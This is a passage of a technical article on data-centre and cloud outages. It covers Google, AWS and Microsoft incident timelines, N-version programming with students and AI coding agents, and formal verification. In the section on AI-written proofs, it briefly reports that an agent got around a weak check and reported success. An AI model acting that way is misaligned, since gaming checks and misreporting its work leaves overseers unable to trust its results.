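In a hypothetical example, a service runs in three data centres, any one of which can carry the whole load. Each data centre loses power once every ten years, and once every five years an administrator sends a bad setting to all three. Over a century, the data centre operators record 30 power outages but none of the bad settings, because the buildings were working normally. The service has 20 outages, all from bad settings, unless all three buildings lose power at once.

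People who run data-centre buildings therefore have good reason to worry most about power, while those who run services across many buildings have more reason to worry about software, settings and the network. An organization with a single data centre has to worry about all of these, which may be why power and network are almost level in the second row. With 403 answers, the two-percentage-point gap could easily be due to chance.

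Power's share, in the first row, is uncertain too. It was 54% a year earlier, and Donnellan and colleagues describe the fall to 45% as the reversal of a trend. With only 96 answers, chance alone could shift the result by ten points in either direction.

Many of the power outages happened because backup equipment failed to take over from the main supply. Respondents most often blamed uninterruptible power supplies (39%), which carry the load on batteries until the generators start, followed by the switches that change from one power source to another (34%) and the generators (28%). Donnellan and colleagues don't count a public grid failure as a primary cause, because they expect a data centre to survive one.

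Outages have become less common. The share of operators that had had an outage with some impact in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025. If outages occur at random and all operators face the same risk, each operator went from having an outage about every 2.2 years on average to about every 4.3 years. Most of the improvement came before 2023, and progress has since slowed.

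The survey can't show whether people cause more outages than equipment does, because the Uptime Institute does not accept human error as a primary cause. If poor maintenance keeps a generator from starting, the outage counts as a power failure. When Donnellan and colleagues asked separately about human error, 92% of 220 respondents said it had contributed at least a little to their serious outages. The most common example was staff not following procedures. In the other survey, 87% of 98 respondents thought that better management, processes or configuration would have prevented their outage. Such answers benefit from hindsight, and respondents may not have known beforehand what to prevent.

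Power was also not prominent among the worst public outages of 2025. Donnellan and colleagues describe ten that they rate as severe. Ransomware attacks caused three, fires caused two, and a cooling failure after a maintenance mistake caused one. Software or configuration errors caused the other four, including those at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare.

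## Three large cloud outages of 2025 and 2026, step by step

Cloud companies often publish a report after a large outage. Unlike a table of causes, these reports describe the order of events and explain why the spare copies did not help. The companies choose what to disclose about their own failures, so the reports are more reliable on how an outage unfolded than on how hard it was to foresee.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft each had a large outage in 2025 or 2026 that began when particular conditions triggered a dormant defect in a system already in service. All three companies divide their data centres into regions and try to keep the regions separate so that a failure in one leaves the others working.

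| Outage | What was duplicated | What the copies shared | Trigger | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A program that checks requests, in every region | Code and policy data | A policy with blank fields | 3 hours for the main part |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | A program that updates address records, three copies | The records | One copy running late | 14.5 hours |
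| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Gateway servers around the world | Code and traffic | Heavy traffic while some servers were out of service | 23 hours 50 minutes |

### Google Cloud: a policy that reached every region in seconds

When a customer's program sends Google Cloud a request, such as to fetch a file, Google first checks the request against its policies. One check is whether the customer is within its quota, the limit on how much it may use. Service Control, the program that makes these checks, runs separately in every region and reads policies from a database there. Losing one region's machines, power or database should therefore not affect the others. But Google manages quotas worldwide, so its database software, Spanner, copies every policy change to all the regional databases within seconds.

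Ventrata, a Google customer, copied Google's incident report to its own status page, and Willison (2025) quoted the main passages. The sequence below is based on that copy, Willison's quotations, and the times given in BTW Media and Cyber Security News.

1. On 29 May 2025, Google added code for a new kind of quota check to Service Control. It installed the new version one region at a time. The code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout, so the rollout never tested it.
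2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields entered the database. Spanner copied it to every region.
3. Service Control read the new policy in each region. The new code followed a pointer to data that did not exist, and the program crashed. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.
4. Engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. Within 40 minutes they had used an emergency switch, which Google calls a "red button", to turn off the faulty check.

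The regions had separate machines, but they ran the same code and, within seconds, held the same bad data. The defect was a Bohrbug, since the program crashed every time it read the policy, so adding more regions would not have helped. Google staged the change to the program but not the change to the data that the program read. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many other companies, had a similar outage in November 2025, when its systems sent a bad file to every server.

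Most regions recovered within two hours, according to Google's early analysis, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*. The us-central1 region took much longer because its policy database became overloaded. When Service Control could run again, its many copies there restarted and read their policies from the database at about the same time. BestHub's summary of Google's report lists the lack of "randomized exponential backoff" among the main problems. With this method, a program that gets no answer waits a random time before trying again, and waits longer after each failure.

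Suppose 10,000 copies restart and the database can answer 1,000 requests a second. If all the copies send a request in the same second, the database receives ten times what it can handle. If many of the requests fail and the copies repeat them immediately, the overload continues. If each copy first waited a random time of up to 20 seconds, the database would receive about 500 requests a second, and the last copy would start less than half a minute late.

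Sources report different lengths for the outage because they use different end times. TheNote's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* repeats Google's first figure of three hours, from 10:49 a.m. to 1:49 p.m. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025), a record from an outside monitoring service, lists the incident as open for 7 hours 27 minutes. Some Google products needed the extra time to clear a backlog of requests.

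### What a staged rollout of policies would cost

Google blamed the missing error handling and the lack of a feature flag, a setting that turns new code on for a few projects or regions at first. Google concluded that with a flag it would have caught the problem "in staging", before customers used the code. But a flag would have exposed the problem only if the policy with blank fields had been in the database while Google was gradually turning the code on. In that case, only the first few test projects would have crashed. If Google had finished turning the code on everywhere before anyone entered such a policy, it would have missed the problem, as it did during the region-by-region installation.

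A more dependable measure is to roll out the data in stages as well, with a wait between stages that is longer than the time it takes to notice a problem. In this outage, Google's engineers were already working on the problem after two minutes. With 40 regions and 15-minute waits, Google could send each policy change to one region, then to 2, 4, 8 and 16 more, and finally to the remaining nine. The five waits would add up to an hour and a quarter. The bad policy would then have stopped Service Control only in the first region.

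Staging the rollout makes every policy change take 75 minutes instead of a few seconds. A customer who buys a higher quota has to wait for it, and one who is abusing the service can continue for longer. During the rollout, the regions apply different rules to the same customer, which makes a worldwide quota harder to enforce. Some changes, such as cancelling a stolen password, are too urgent to stage. The company therefore needs a fast route for emergencies, and a bad change sent by that route would again reach every region at once.

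Feature flags also add work, because programmers have to test the code with each flag on and off. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and nobody tests them all. Proper error handling takes less work. Service Control could have rejected a policy with blank fields and kept using the previous one. It could also have let requests through whenever the quota check failed, which is in effect what the emergency switch did. Letting a few customers exceed their quotas for an hour does little harm. Google could not safely let requests through when the failed check is whether someone is allowed to read a file.

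### Amazon Web Services: three updaters and one deleted record

DynamoDB is a database service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that many customers and other AWS services depend on. To reach it, a computer looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. DNS returns the addresses of load balancers, which are machines that spread requests over many servers. AWS adds and removes load balancers all the time, so it uses automatic programs to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date.

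AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how these programs work. The Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for which ones to use. The Enactor carries out the plan by changing the DNS records. AWS ran three independent Enactors in different availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a region, so that updates would continue if one zone failed.

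On the night of 19 October 2025, two Enactors in Northern Virginia interfered with each other. The plan numbers below are invented to make the order easier to follow.

1. Enactor A picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and began applying it to a list of addresses. Unusual delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. The Planner meanwhile went on producing plans. Enactor B picked up plan 150 and quickly applied it to every address on the list.
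3. B then began its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, A finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced plan 150 with plan 100. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
5. B deleted plan 100 because it was old. Plan 100 was now in use, so all the addresses for DynamoDB in that region disappeared.

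From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, clients could not look up DynamoDB's main address in Northern Virginia, although its servers were still running. Deleting the plan in use had also left the records in an inconsistent state that no Enactor could change, so engineers had to repair them by hand. The defect was a Heisenbug, but retrying did not help because all three Enactors shared the damaged data.

A single Enactor working through one plan at a time could not have overwritten a newer plan with an older one. It also would not have had to wait for other Enactors. AWS explains that Enactors can block one another when they update the same address, but it does not give the cause of that night's unusual delays. Adding Enactors introduced this rare, sudden problem but made a gradual one less likely. If a single Enactor stopped with no duplicates running, the DNS records would slowly go out of date, and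 customers would notice once enough of the listed load balancers had failed or become too busy.

Standby systems can also cause outages by acting when they should be idle. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages that made the news between 12 and 17 November 2026. One was at Workday, whose software handles payroll and staff records for other companies. Services at its disaster recovery site unexpectedly wrote to the databases customers were using and left the data inconsistent.

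### Why AWS took twelve more hours to recover

Engineers identified the DNS records as the problem after 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 a.m. on 20 October. Customers could reach DynamoDB again by 2:40, less than three hours after the outage began, but other services took far longer to recover.

| Part of AWS in Northern Virginia | Trouble began | Working again | What held it up |
|---|---|---|---|
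| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. | Engineers had to repair the records by hand |
| Starting new virtual machines | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. | Two management systems had more work than they could handle |
| Network load balancers | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. | Working machines failed their health checks |
| Some Redshift data warehouses | 11:47 p.m. | 4:05 a.m. on 21 October | They were waiting for new virtual machines |

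AWS rents out virtual machines, which run on its physical servers. A management program holds a lease on each server, which is a temporary record that the program is in charge of that server. To keep the lease, the program has to check the server every few minutes. The check needs DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Virtual machines that were already running continued normally, but AWS could not start new ones on a server without a lease.

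When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew all the expired leases at once. There were so many leases that attempts timed out before finishing, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse".

A simplified example shows how a system can run at full capacity and still stop making progress. Suppose 5,000 servers need a lease, the program can handle 100 requests a minute, and each request expires after ten minutes. The first 1,000 servers get their leases. The other 4,000 requests expire, and those servers send new ones, which join the back of the queue. If the program doesn't discard expired requests, it spends the next 40 minutes processing them, and by then the new requests have expired too. Admitting only 1,000 requests at a time would give every server a lease within 50 minutes.

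AWS had no established procedure for this situation. After trying several other steps, its engineers limited the incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected management machines, which emptied their queues. Every server had a lease by 5:28. But each new virtual machine also needs network settings before it can communicate, and the system that sends out those settings was hours behind. It caught up at 10:36.

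The late settings then disrupted the load balancers. An automatic health check tests each machine and removes failing ones from service. It began testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so they failed, passed a little later and failed again. The constant changes slowed the health checks, and the delays caused the system to take whole zones out of service. This left some customers with too few machines for their traffic. The errors stopped at 9:36, when engineers turned off the automatic removal and put all the healthy machines back.

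Redshift, a service for analysing large amounts of data, depended on two parts of AWS that were not working properly. Its groups of machines need passwords that expire and that AWS has to renew. When the renewals failed, an automatic program tried to replace the machines, but no new ones were available. The last groups did not work again until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 25 hours after engineers repaired the DNS records.

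AWS's online support centre switched to another region as planned, but a program there supplied wrong information about customers' accounts, and the centre locked out legitimate users. The designers had prepared for the program to give no answer, but not a wrong one. A fail-fast program would have stopped, and the centre would have bypassed it.

Many of these delays came from code that seldom runs under such load. In the telephone network that Kuhn studied, most software failures likewise occurred while a switch was recovering from another problem. AWS plans to add tests of the lease recovery, limit new work according to the length of the queue, and cap the capacity that one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The drawback of the cap is that if most of a customer's machines really are broken, the load balancer will keep sending some requests to them.

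### What separate regions cost

After the outage, AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, presumably because the race could have happened in any region. The race emptied DynamoDB's record only in Northern Virginia, because each region had its own plans and records. Google's regions shared the data that triggered its crash, and all of them failed.

AWS's regions were not completely separate. For about an hour and a half, some Redshift customers in every region could not run queries, because a defect made Redshift look up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Companies can find such links by cutting one region off on purpose and seeing what stops elsewhere, but the test itself may cause an outage.

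Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage prompted discussions about running services in several regions and about leaving the public cloud. A service that needs 100 servers to carry its full load needs 200 across two regions if either region must be able to carry that load alone. Across three regions it needs 150, with 50 in each, so that any two regions can carry the load. The service's owner should keep these servers running, because a customer who waits for an outage to rent them will be competing with other customers for servers.

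Data are harder to duplicate than servers. If two regions are 4,000 kilometres apart, a signal in glass fibre takes at least 40 milliseconds to travel there and back. A service can wait for the distant region to confirm each change, which slows every update, or continue without waiting and risk losing the latest changes when it switches to that region. During the AWS outage, changes were slow to pass between the copies in Northern Virginia and those in other regions, but the copies had caught up by 2:32 a.m.

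Running in a second region is worth paying for if it costs less than the outages it would prevent. A business that loses $10,000 an hour would have lost $145,000 in the 14.5-hour outage. If it expects one such outage every five years, it should pay no more than $29,000 a year to avoid them. Many small companies would spend more than that on the additional servers and on staff to keep the two regions synchronized, so they are better off accepting the outage. A hospital or a bank would choose the second region because an outage there does more harm.

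### Microsoft 365: a July change that failed in November

People reach their mailboxes in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, through gateway servers that route their requests. Microsoft has many of these servers in each region, and software moves traffic away from any that stop responding. Microsoft also has a second, independently designed gateway system that some services can switch to. Exchange Online cannot switch to it, "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted in Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

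In July 2026, Microsoft changed the Windows software on the gateway servers to fix an earlier problem. It rolled the change out over several weeks and saw nothing wrong. The new code then ran worldwide for more than three months. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report on the outage, the defect existed only in a configuration that Exchange Online used, not in standard Windows. It therefore could not appear on the many other computers that run Windows.

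Three conditions coincided on 12 November. About 15 hours before the outage, a problem with Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, moved its traffic to the gateway that Exchange uses. Isolated servers began to fail in some regions. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. Then the American working day brought the daily peak in traffic. Servers began locking up, and the software moved their traffic to others, which also locked up. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026).

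Microsoft gave two different explanations for the missing 14%. The preliminary report attributed it to an unrelated issue the day before, and the final report to planned maintenance. The difference matters for prevention because a company can postpone planned work when traffic is high. But Microsoft concluded that the three conditions together were within the normal range and would have done no harm without the defect. If so, a rule that blocks maintenance when it would leave too little capacity, like the one Google built into CAPA, would have allowed this work.

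### Why the tests missed it

The defect made servers with many processor cores lock up under heavy load. Cores are the parts of a processor that carry out instructions, and a large server has dozens running at once. When two cores need to change the same data, a lock makes one wait until the other has finished. Microsoft's load tests used older, less powerful machines with fewer cores, and the test traffic differed from real traffic.

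Suppose each request holds the same lock for ten microseconds, so the server can handle at most 100,000 requests a second however many cores it has. If each core can handle 5,000 requests a second, a server with 16 cores never exceeds 80,000, and engineers can test it at full load for weeks without reaching the lock's limit. On a server with 32 cores, the cores could handle 160,000. At full load, requests then arrive faster than the lock allows and pile up until the server stops responding.

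The gradual rollout did include the newer servers, but it missed the defect because the three conditions did not coincide during the rollout. If they coincide at random about once every four months, a four-week rollout has about a one in five chance of including such an event. To have a 90% chance, Microsoft would have had to extend the rollout to about nine months, leaving most servers with the problem that the July change was meant to fix. Testing on the largest servers with realistic traffic would have been much quicker, but it requires buying the same expensive machines for the laboratory and updating the tests whenever the hardware or the traffic changes.

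### Fifteen hours to find the way back

The impact began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November and ended at 16:10 the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Some customers got their email back earlier. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) describes a personal outage of nearly 18 hours. The full outage lasted almost 24 hours, which is as much downtime as 99.9% availability allows in 2.7 years.

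Engineers took about three hours to establish that the overload came from missing servers and not from more users. Restarting servers did not help, because waiting traffic overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. The next day, connection attempts also swamped a telecommunications network of the US aviation regulator, with 1,000 arriving every four to five seconds. According to Hochstein, the current hypothesis is that a newly installed router was the trigger.

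Microsoft's tools for undoing a change did little to help either, because the faulty change was months old. Engineers began restoring the earlier code at 07:20 UTC, 15 hours into the outage, and returned servers to service in batches, starting with Asia and the Pacific. In Google's outage, the bad policy had just arrived, and engineers found the cause in ten minutes. A dormant defect is harder to trace when ordinary traffic triggers it, because engineers have no recent change to suspect and reverse.

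Microsoft told customers in its preliminary report that no email had been lost. In its final report, it acknowledged that some delayed messages had expired before delivery, according to the Neowin article quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026). The messages were for consumer mailboxes unused for more than 30 days, and the senders received a notice.

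### What spare capacity costs

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how a few server failures can start such a chain reaction. A gateway has 100 servers, and each locks up if its load exceeds 100 units. Peak traffic is 7,000 units, or 70 per server. With 14 servers out of service, the others carry 81 each. If Teams then adds a fifth to the traffic, they carry 98 each, still within the limit. But if three more servers fail, the remaining 83 have to carry 101 each, and they all lock up. If all 100 servers had been in service at the start, it would have taken 17 failures to overload the rest.

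This gateway would need 118 servers to withstand the loss of 14 to maintenance and 20 more to failures, which is 18% more equipment that is idle on most days. That is enough only if the owner knows how much traffic a server can handle. If a defect lowers the true limit from 100 units to 70, the gateway needs 120 working servers to handle the same traffic. Microsoft had tested smaller machines, so it could not have known the true limit of its largest ones.

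A cheaper measure is to refuse some requests. In the example, the 83 remaining servers could carry 8,300 of the 8,400 units. If the gateway refused the other 100, about 1% of users would see an error and the rest would notice nothing. The gateway has to refuse requests early and with very little work, or the refusals will overload it too. Its owner must also set the limit below the point at which servers lock up, so on busy days the gateway will refuse some users it could have served.

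Working barriers between regions would have limited the outage even if nobody knew a server's capacity. Microsoft had such barriers, but they "did not stop the cascading failure", which the preliminary report attributed to "a separate issue". Barriers also require more servers, because a region that cannot send its excess traffic elsewhere needs enough for its own busiest hour, even though servers on the other side of the world, where it is night, are lightly used at that time.

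## Two remedies for shared software faults: independently written versions and mathematical proof

Restarting the software or running an identical copy does not help against a Bohrbug like the one that crashed Google's quota checks in every region. Engineers can instead run versions with different code, or prove mathematically that the code does what it should.

In N-version programming, N teams separately write the same program from one specification, a document that describes what the program must do. All the versions run on every input, and a small program called a voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

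Two versions can detect an error but not correct it. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two early uses. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if their two programs disagreed. Detection alone was enough in these cases because the pilots had backup procedures and a stopped train is safe. In an online service, every disagreement would cause an outage, so the service needs at least three versions.

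### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson suspected that programmers make similar mistakes even when they work independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Much of the work was geometry, such as checking whether some points fit inside a circle of a given size. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been tested several million times.

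Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 126 such inputs. The actual count was about 100 standard deviations above that prediction (the test statistic was 100.51), and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

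By these counts, voting among three versions would have cut failures by a factor of 19. The average version failed on 702 inputs in a million, while at least two members of a randomly chosen trio would have failed together on about 37. If failures had been independent, that number would have been about one, a reduction by a factor of more than 600. Voting was therefore well worthwhile, but an engineer who simply multiplied the failure rates would have underestimated a trio's failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Any of the six perfect versions would have done better than the average trio, but nobody could have identified them beforehand, because all 27 versions had passed their 200 tests.

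### Why separate programmers fail on the same inputs

Some of the students had made the same mistake. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but these students forgot to check for 180 degrees. The mistake made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed every time the other did.

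The same mistake did not always cause failures on the same inputs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The mistake made each of their versions fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made two or more of them fail together only eight times. Seemingly unrelated mistakes in different parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same input. The shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so they did not come from one teacher or one course.

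A likely explanation is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version has a 10% chance of failing on a hard input, and no version fails on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000 overall. The table compares this case with one in which all inputs are equally hard and each version has the same overall failure rate as here.

| Failures per million inputs | All inputs equally difficult | 1% of inputs hard |
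|---|---|---|
| One version | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two versions, both failing | 1 | 100 |
| Three versions, at least two failing | 3 | 280 |

The three versions still fail less often than a single one, but by a factor of 3.6 instead of more than 300. Five versions would reduce the failures to 86 per million. But voting makes failure more likely on hard inputs that most programmers get wrong. If each version has a 60% chance of failing on an input, a majority of three fails 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%.

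### The advocates' objections

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the experiment had not tested the method properly. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics thought that the students' programs had been poorly developed and tested. Knight and Leveson replied that their average version had failed on only 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, although they conceded that the inputs in that experiment may have been chosen to be difficult. They also cited a study of eight versions in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused coincident failures. If that holds generally, testing mainly removes faults that voting would have masked anyway, so voting helps less as the versions improve.

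Avizienis and his colleagues had also written six versions of a flight-control program in six languages and found only one identical pair among 82 faults. But they had counted identical faults rather than inputs on which several versions failed, so they could not test whether the failures were independent. They also argued that a program with a six-page specification left little room for diversity, whereas their own specification had 64 pages. Knight and Leveson pointed out that the longer specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which made the versions more alike.

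Another critic, Mark Joseph, argued that the system produces a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors. If they all give different answers, the voter finds no majority and can report a failure. This distinction matters for safety, but users waiting for an answer still experience an outage.

The best support for Knight and Leveson came from a larger experiment led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, which NASA's group ran on 921,000 inputs. The group, which included one of the critics, also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Voting by three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the correlation of faults debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of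 N-Version Programming*. All the programmers in the early experiments were students, and professionals might make fewer shared mistakes. However, one participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a version whose failures coincided with those of a version by a student who had none.

Another objection, raised by Jim Gray and Daniel Siewiorek, is that design faults take a long time to repair. A technician can replace a disc within a day, but programmers may need weeks to find and fix a mistake. Suppose that each of three versions fails once a year on average, that failures are independent, and that a failed version stays out of service until someone fixes its fault. If each repair takes one day, the system keeps a working majority for 62 years on average. If each takes 60 days, the average falls below two years.

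Operators can return a version to service sooner if they leave the bug in place, but they must first bring its data up to date with the other versions' data. Avizienis's group had the other versions supply the missing data. This requires all the versions to store the same internal variables, which again makes them more alike.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Writing N versions of a program costs about N times as much as writing one, which largely confined the method to safety-critical systems. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made extra versions much cheaper. Whether these versions are worth running depends on how often programs written by different models fail on the same inputs.

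Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. For a second set of 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Two models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by about two to eight percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even if they came from different companies.

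Some of this agreement probably comes from the questions. A plausible wrong answer attracts people as well as models, so 33% is a low baseline. But some models are also less separate than they appear. Two models, one from Google and one from Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI programmers. They used the original specification, 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests, and 27 of those programs never failed on a million further inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

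Voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, a factor of only three. The figures imply that about 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 or so inputs. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs used the circle through all three, which is sometimes larger. Ron and colleagues trace most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but this mistake looks more like a misunderstanding of geometry, like the one the students made 40 years earlier.

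Adding more versions to each vote would have helped little. If 18 of 48 versions share a mistake, they make up a majority in 31% of all possible groups of three and 27% of all groups of five. Voting did protect against the worst version, which failed on more than 10,000 inputs, whereas no group of three failed on more than 419.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similarly modest benefit when they tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. They first removed programs that failed basic tests. On average, 88% of the rest were fully correct, and voting raised this to 90% with three versions and 91% with five. This gain was less than half of what independent failures would have allowed, and about a quarter when all the versions came from one model. Changing the models' instructions made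 almost no difference. The best single model reached 98%, slightly more than the 97% reached by the best combination of two models.

It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, but Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed less similar sets of tests. These results do not directly conflict, because Kim's group compared which wrong answers two models chose, while Nogueira's group compared which tests they failed. More capable models have since replaced the ones in all three studies.

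A company that wants reliable software would therefore do better to find the best model first. It could still have other models write versions and compare the versions' outputs before release, since every disagreement reveals a bug or an ambiguous specification. This would avoid having to run and update several programs for years. Such comparisons miss any mistake that all the versions share.

### What a proof covers

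In formal verification, engineers write a program's specification in exact mathematical language and then prove that no possible run of the program violates it. Software called a proof checker verifies each step of the proof. A test shows that a program works for one input, whereas a proof can cover every input and every order in which events might happen.

A proof can't show that a requirement is missing from the specification. For example, the specification for a program that must return the larger of two numbers might require only that the result be at least as large as both. A program that always returned some enormous number would satisfy this for any numbers it was likely to receive, so the specification must also require that the result be one of the two. A proof also relies on assumptions, such as that the proof checker works and that the hardware, the network and the surrounding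 programs behave as described.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining how well such assumptions hold. They found 16 bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which keep copies of data consistent across several servers.

| Where the bugs were | Bugs | Example |
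|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network, discs and operating system | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out a repeated request twice without violating the specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported any program as correct if part of the tool itself crashed |

None of the bugs was in the protocols, the rules that keep the servers in agreement. Protocols are hard to get right, and all four unverified systems that Fonseca and colleagues also examined had protocol bugs. The proofs had therefore worked for the part they covered.

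Nine of the 11 bugs in the first row made servers crash or hang, and one could have stopped every copy. A Verdi server that had been down asked the leading server for a list of all the requests it had missed. If there were more than 500,000, the leader ran out of a limited kind of memory while preparing the list and crashed. The next leader would then be asked for the same list, so one recovering server could bring down all the others in turn, much as AT&T's switches brought each other down in 1990. The code that crashed was in the verified part of the system, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

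The bug in IronFleet's specification shows that a proof can succeed even when the specification omits a requirement. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to disable the code that recognizes repeated requests, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that their specification had never included this protection. Deliberately breaking a program in this way is a good test of a specification. If the proof still succeeds, the specification does not require the behavior that was removed.

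The three systems also lacked many features that commercial systems need. Fonseca and colleagues sorted a year of confirmed bug reports for the four unverified systems, 555 in all. Of these, 390 concerned data storage and management tools and only 12 concerned protocols, so proofs of the protocols alone would have removed about 2% of the bugs.

### Proofs written by AI

Verified software stayed rare because people had to write the proofs by hand, as *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains. AI agents can now do much of this work. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes a program and its proof together. It succeeded on all seven specifications tested, each for a database spread over several machines, while standard coding agents succeeded on two. The system took an average of 6.9 hours and cost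 an average of $106 per specification.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) went further and verified a complete small operating system, xv6, with the help of AI agents. The work took 102 days and produced 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which would have crashed it, and one in the standard mathematical description of the processor. The proof covers several processor cores running at once and a power failure at any moment. Tandem's software was about 600 times as large as xv6, so a similar proof for a commercial system would be much more work.

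The main theorem specifies what may appear on the screen. If a user types a command to print "hello world", for example, the system may print only that or one of several error messages. But the theorem does not require the system to print anything, so a system that waited forever would satisfy it, although users would call that an outage. Kaashoek and Zeldovich have not yet proved that every program keeps making progress, which is the most important gap for a study of outages.

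AI agents also make it easier to produce a proof of the wrong thing. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that agents wrote and proved. In one program, a step that derives encryption keys had values in the wrong order yet passed every check. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) warns that agents "can just as easily produce convincing evidence for incorrect software". It proposes that the complex programs that search for proofs supply a certificate for each result, which a small, separately verified program checks, so that neither the agent nor the search programs need to be trusted. This would prevent some of the tool failures that Fonseca and colleagues found, but people would still have to check that the specification correctly describes what the software should do.

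Like mathematical proof, N-version programming can miss errors in the specification, because all the teams normally work from the same one. Knight and Leveson mention an earlier project that used two independent specifications, written in a formal language and mathematically checked for agreement before anyone wrote the programs. This catches a requirement that one author forgot but not one that both forgot.

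### Which outages a proof would prevent

A proof could have helped more with some of the outages in earlier sections than with others. The judgements below are made in hindsight and assume that someone would have included the right requirement.

| Outage | Could a proof have prevented it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T, 1990 | Probably | A proof covering messages that arrive at any moment would have exposed the bug |
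| Google Cloud, 2025 | Probably | The program could not have met a requirement to survive every possible policy |
| AWS, 2025 | Probably | A proof covering all three updaters and any delay would have exposed the race |
| Microsoft 365, 2026 | Uncertain | Proofs can show that programs never wait for each other forever, but seldom that they are fast enough |
| Missing newsgroup posts at Online | No | The mail server worked correctly with the wrong settings |
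| Northwest Airlines, 2000 | No | A contractor cut both lines |

Separately written versions would have been a less dependable remedy for the first three. Three teams might all have forgotten that a policy can have blank fields, and three separately written updaters at AWS would still have used the same records.

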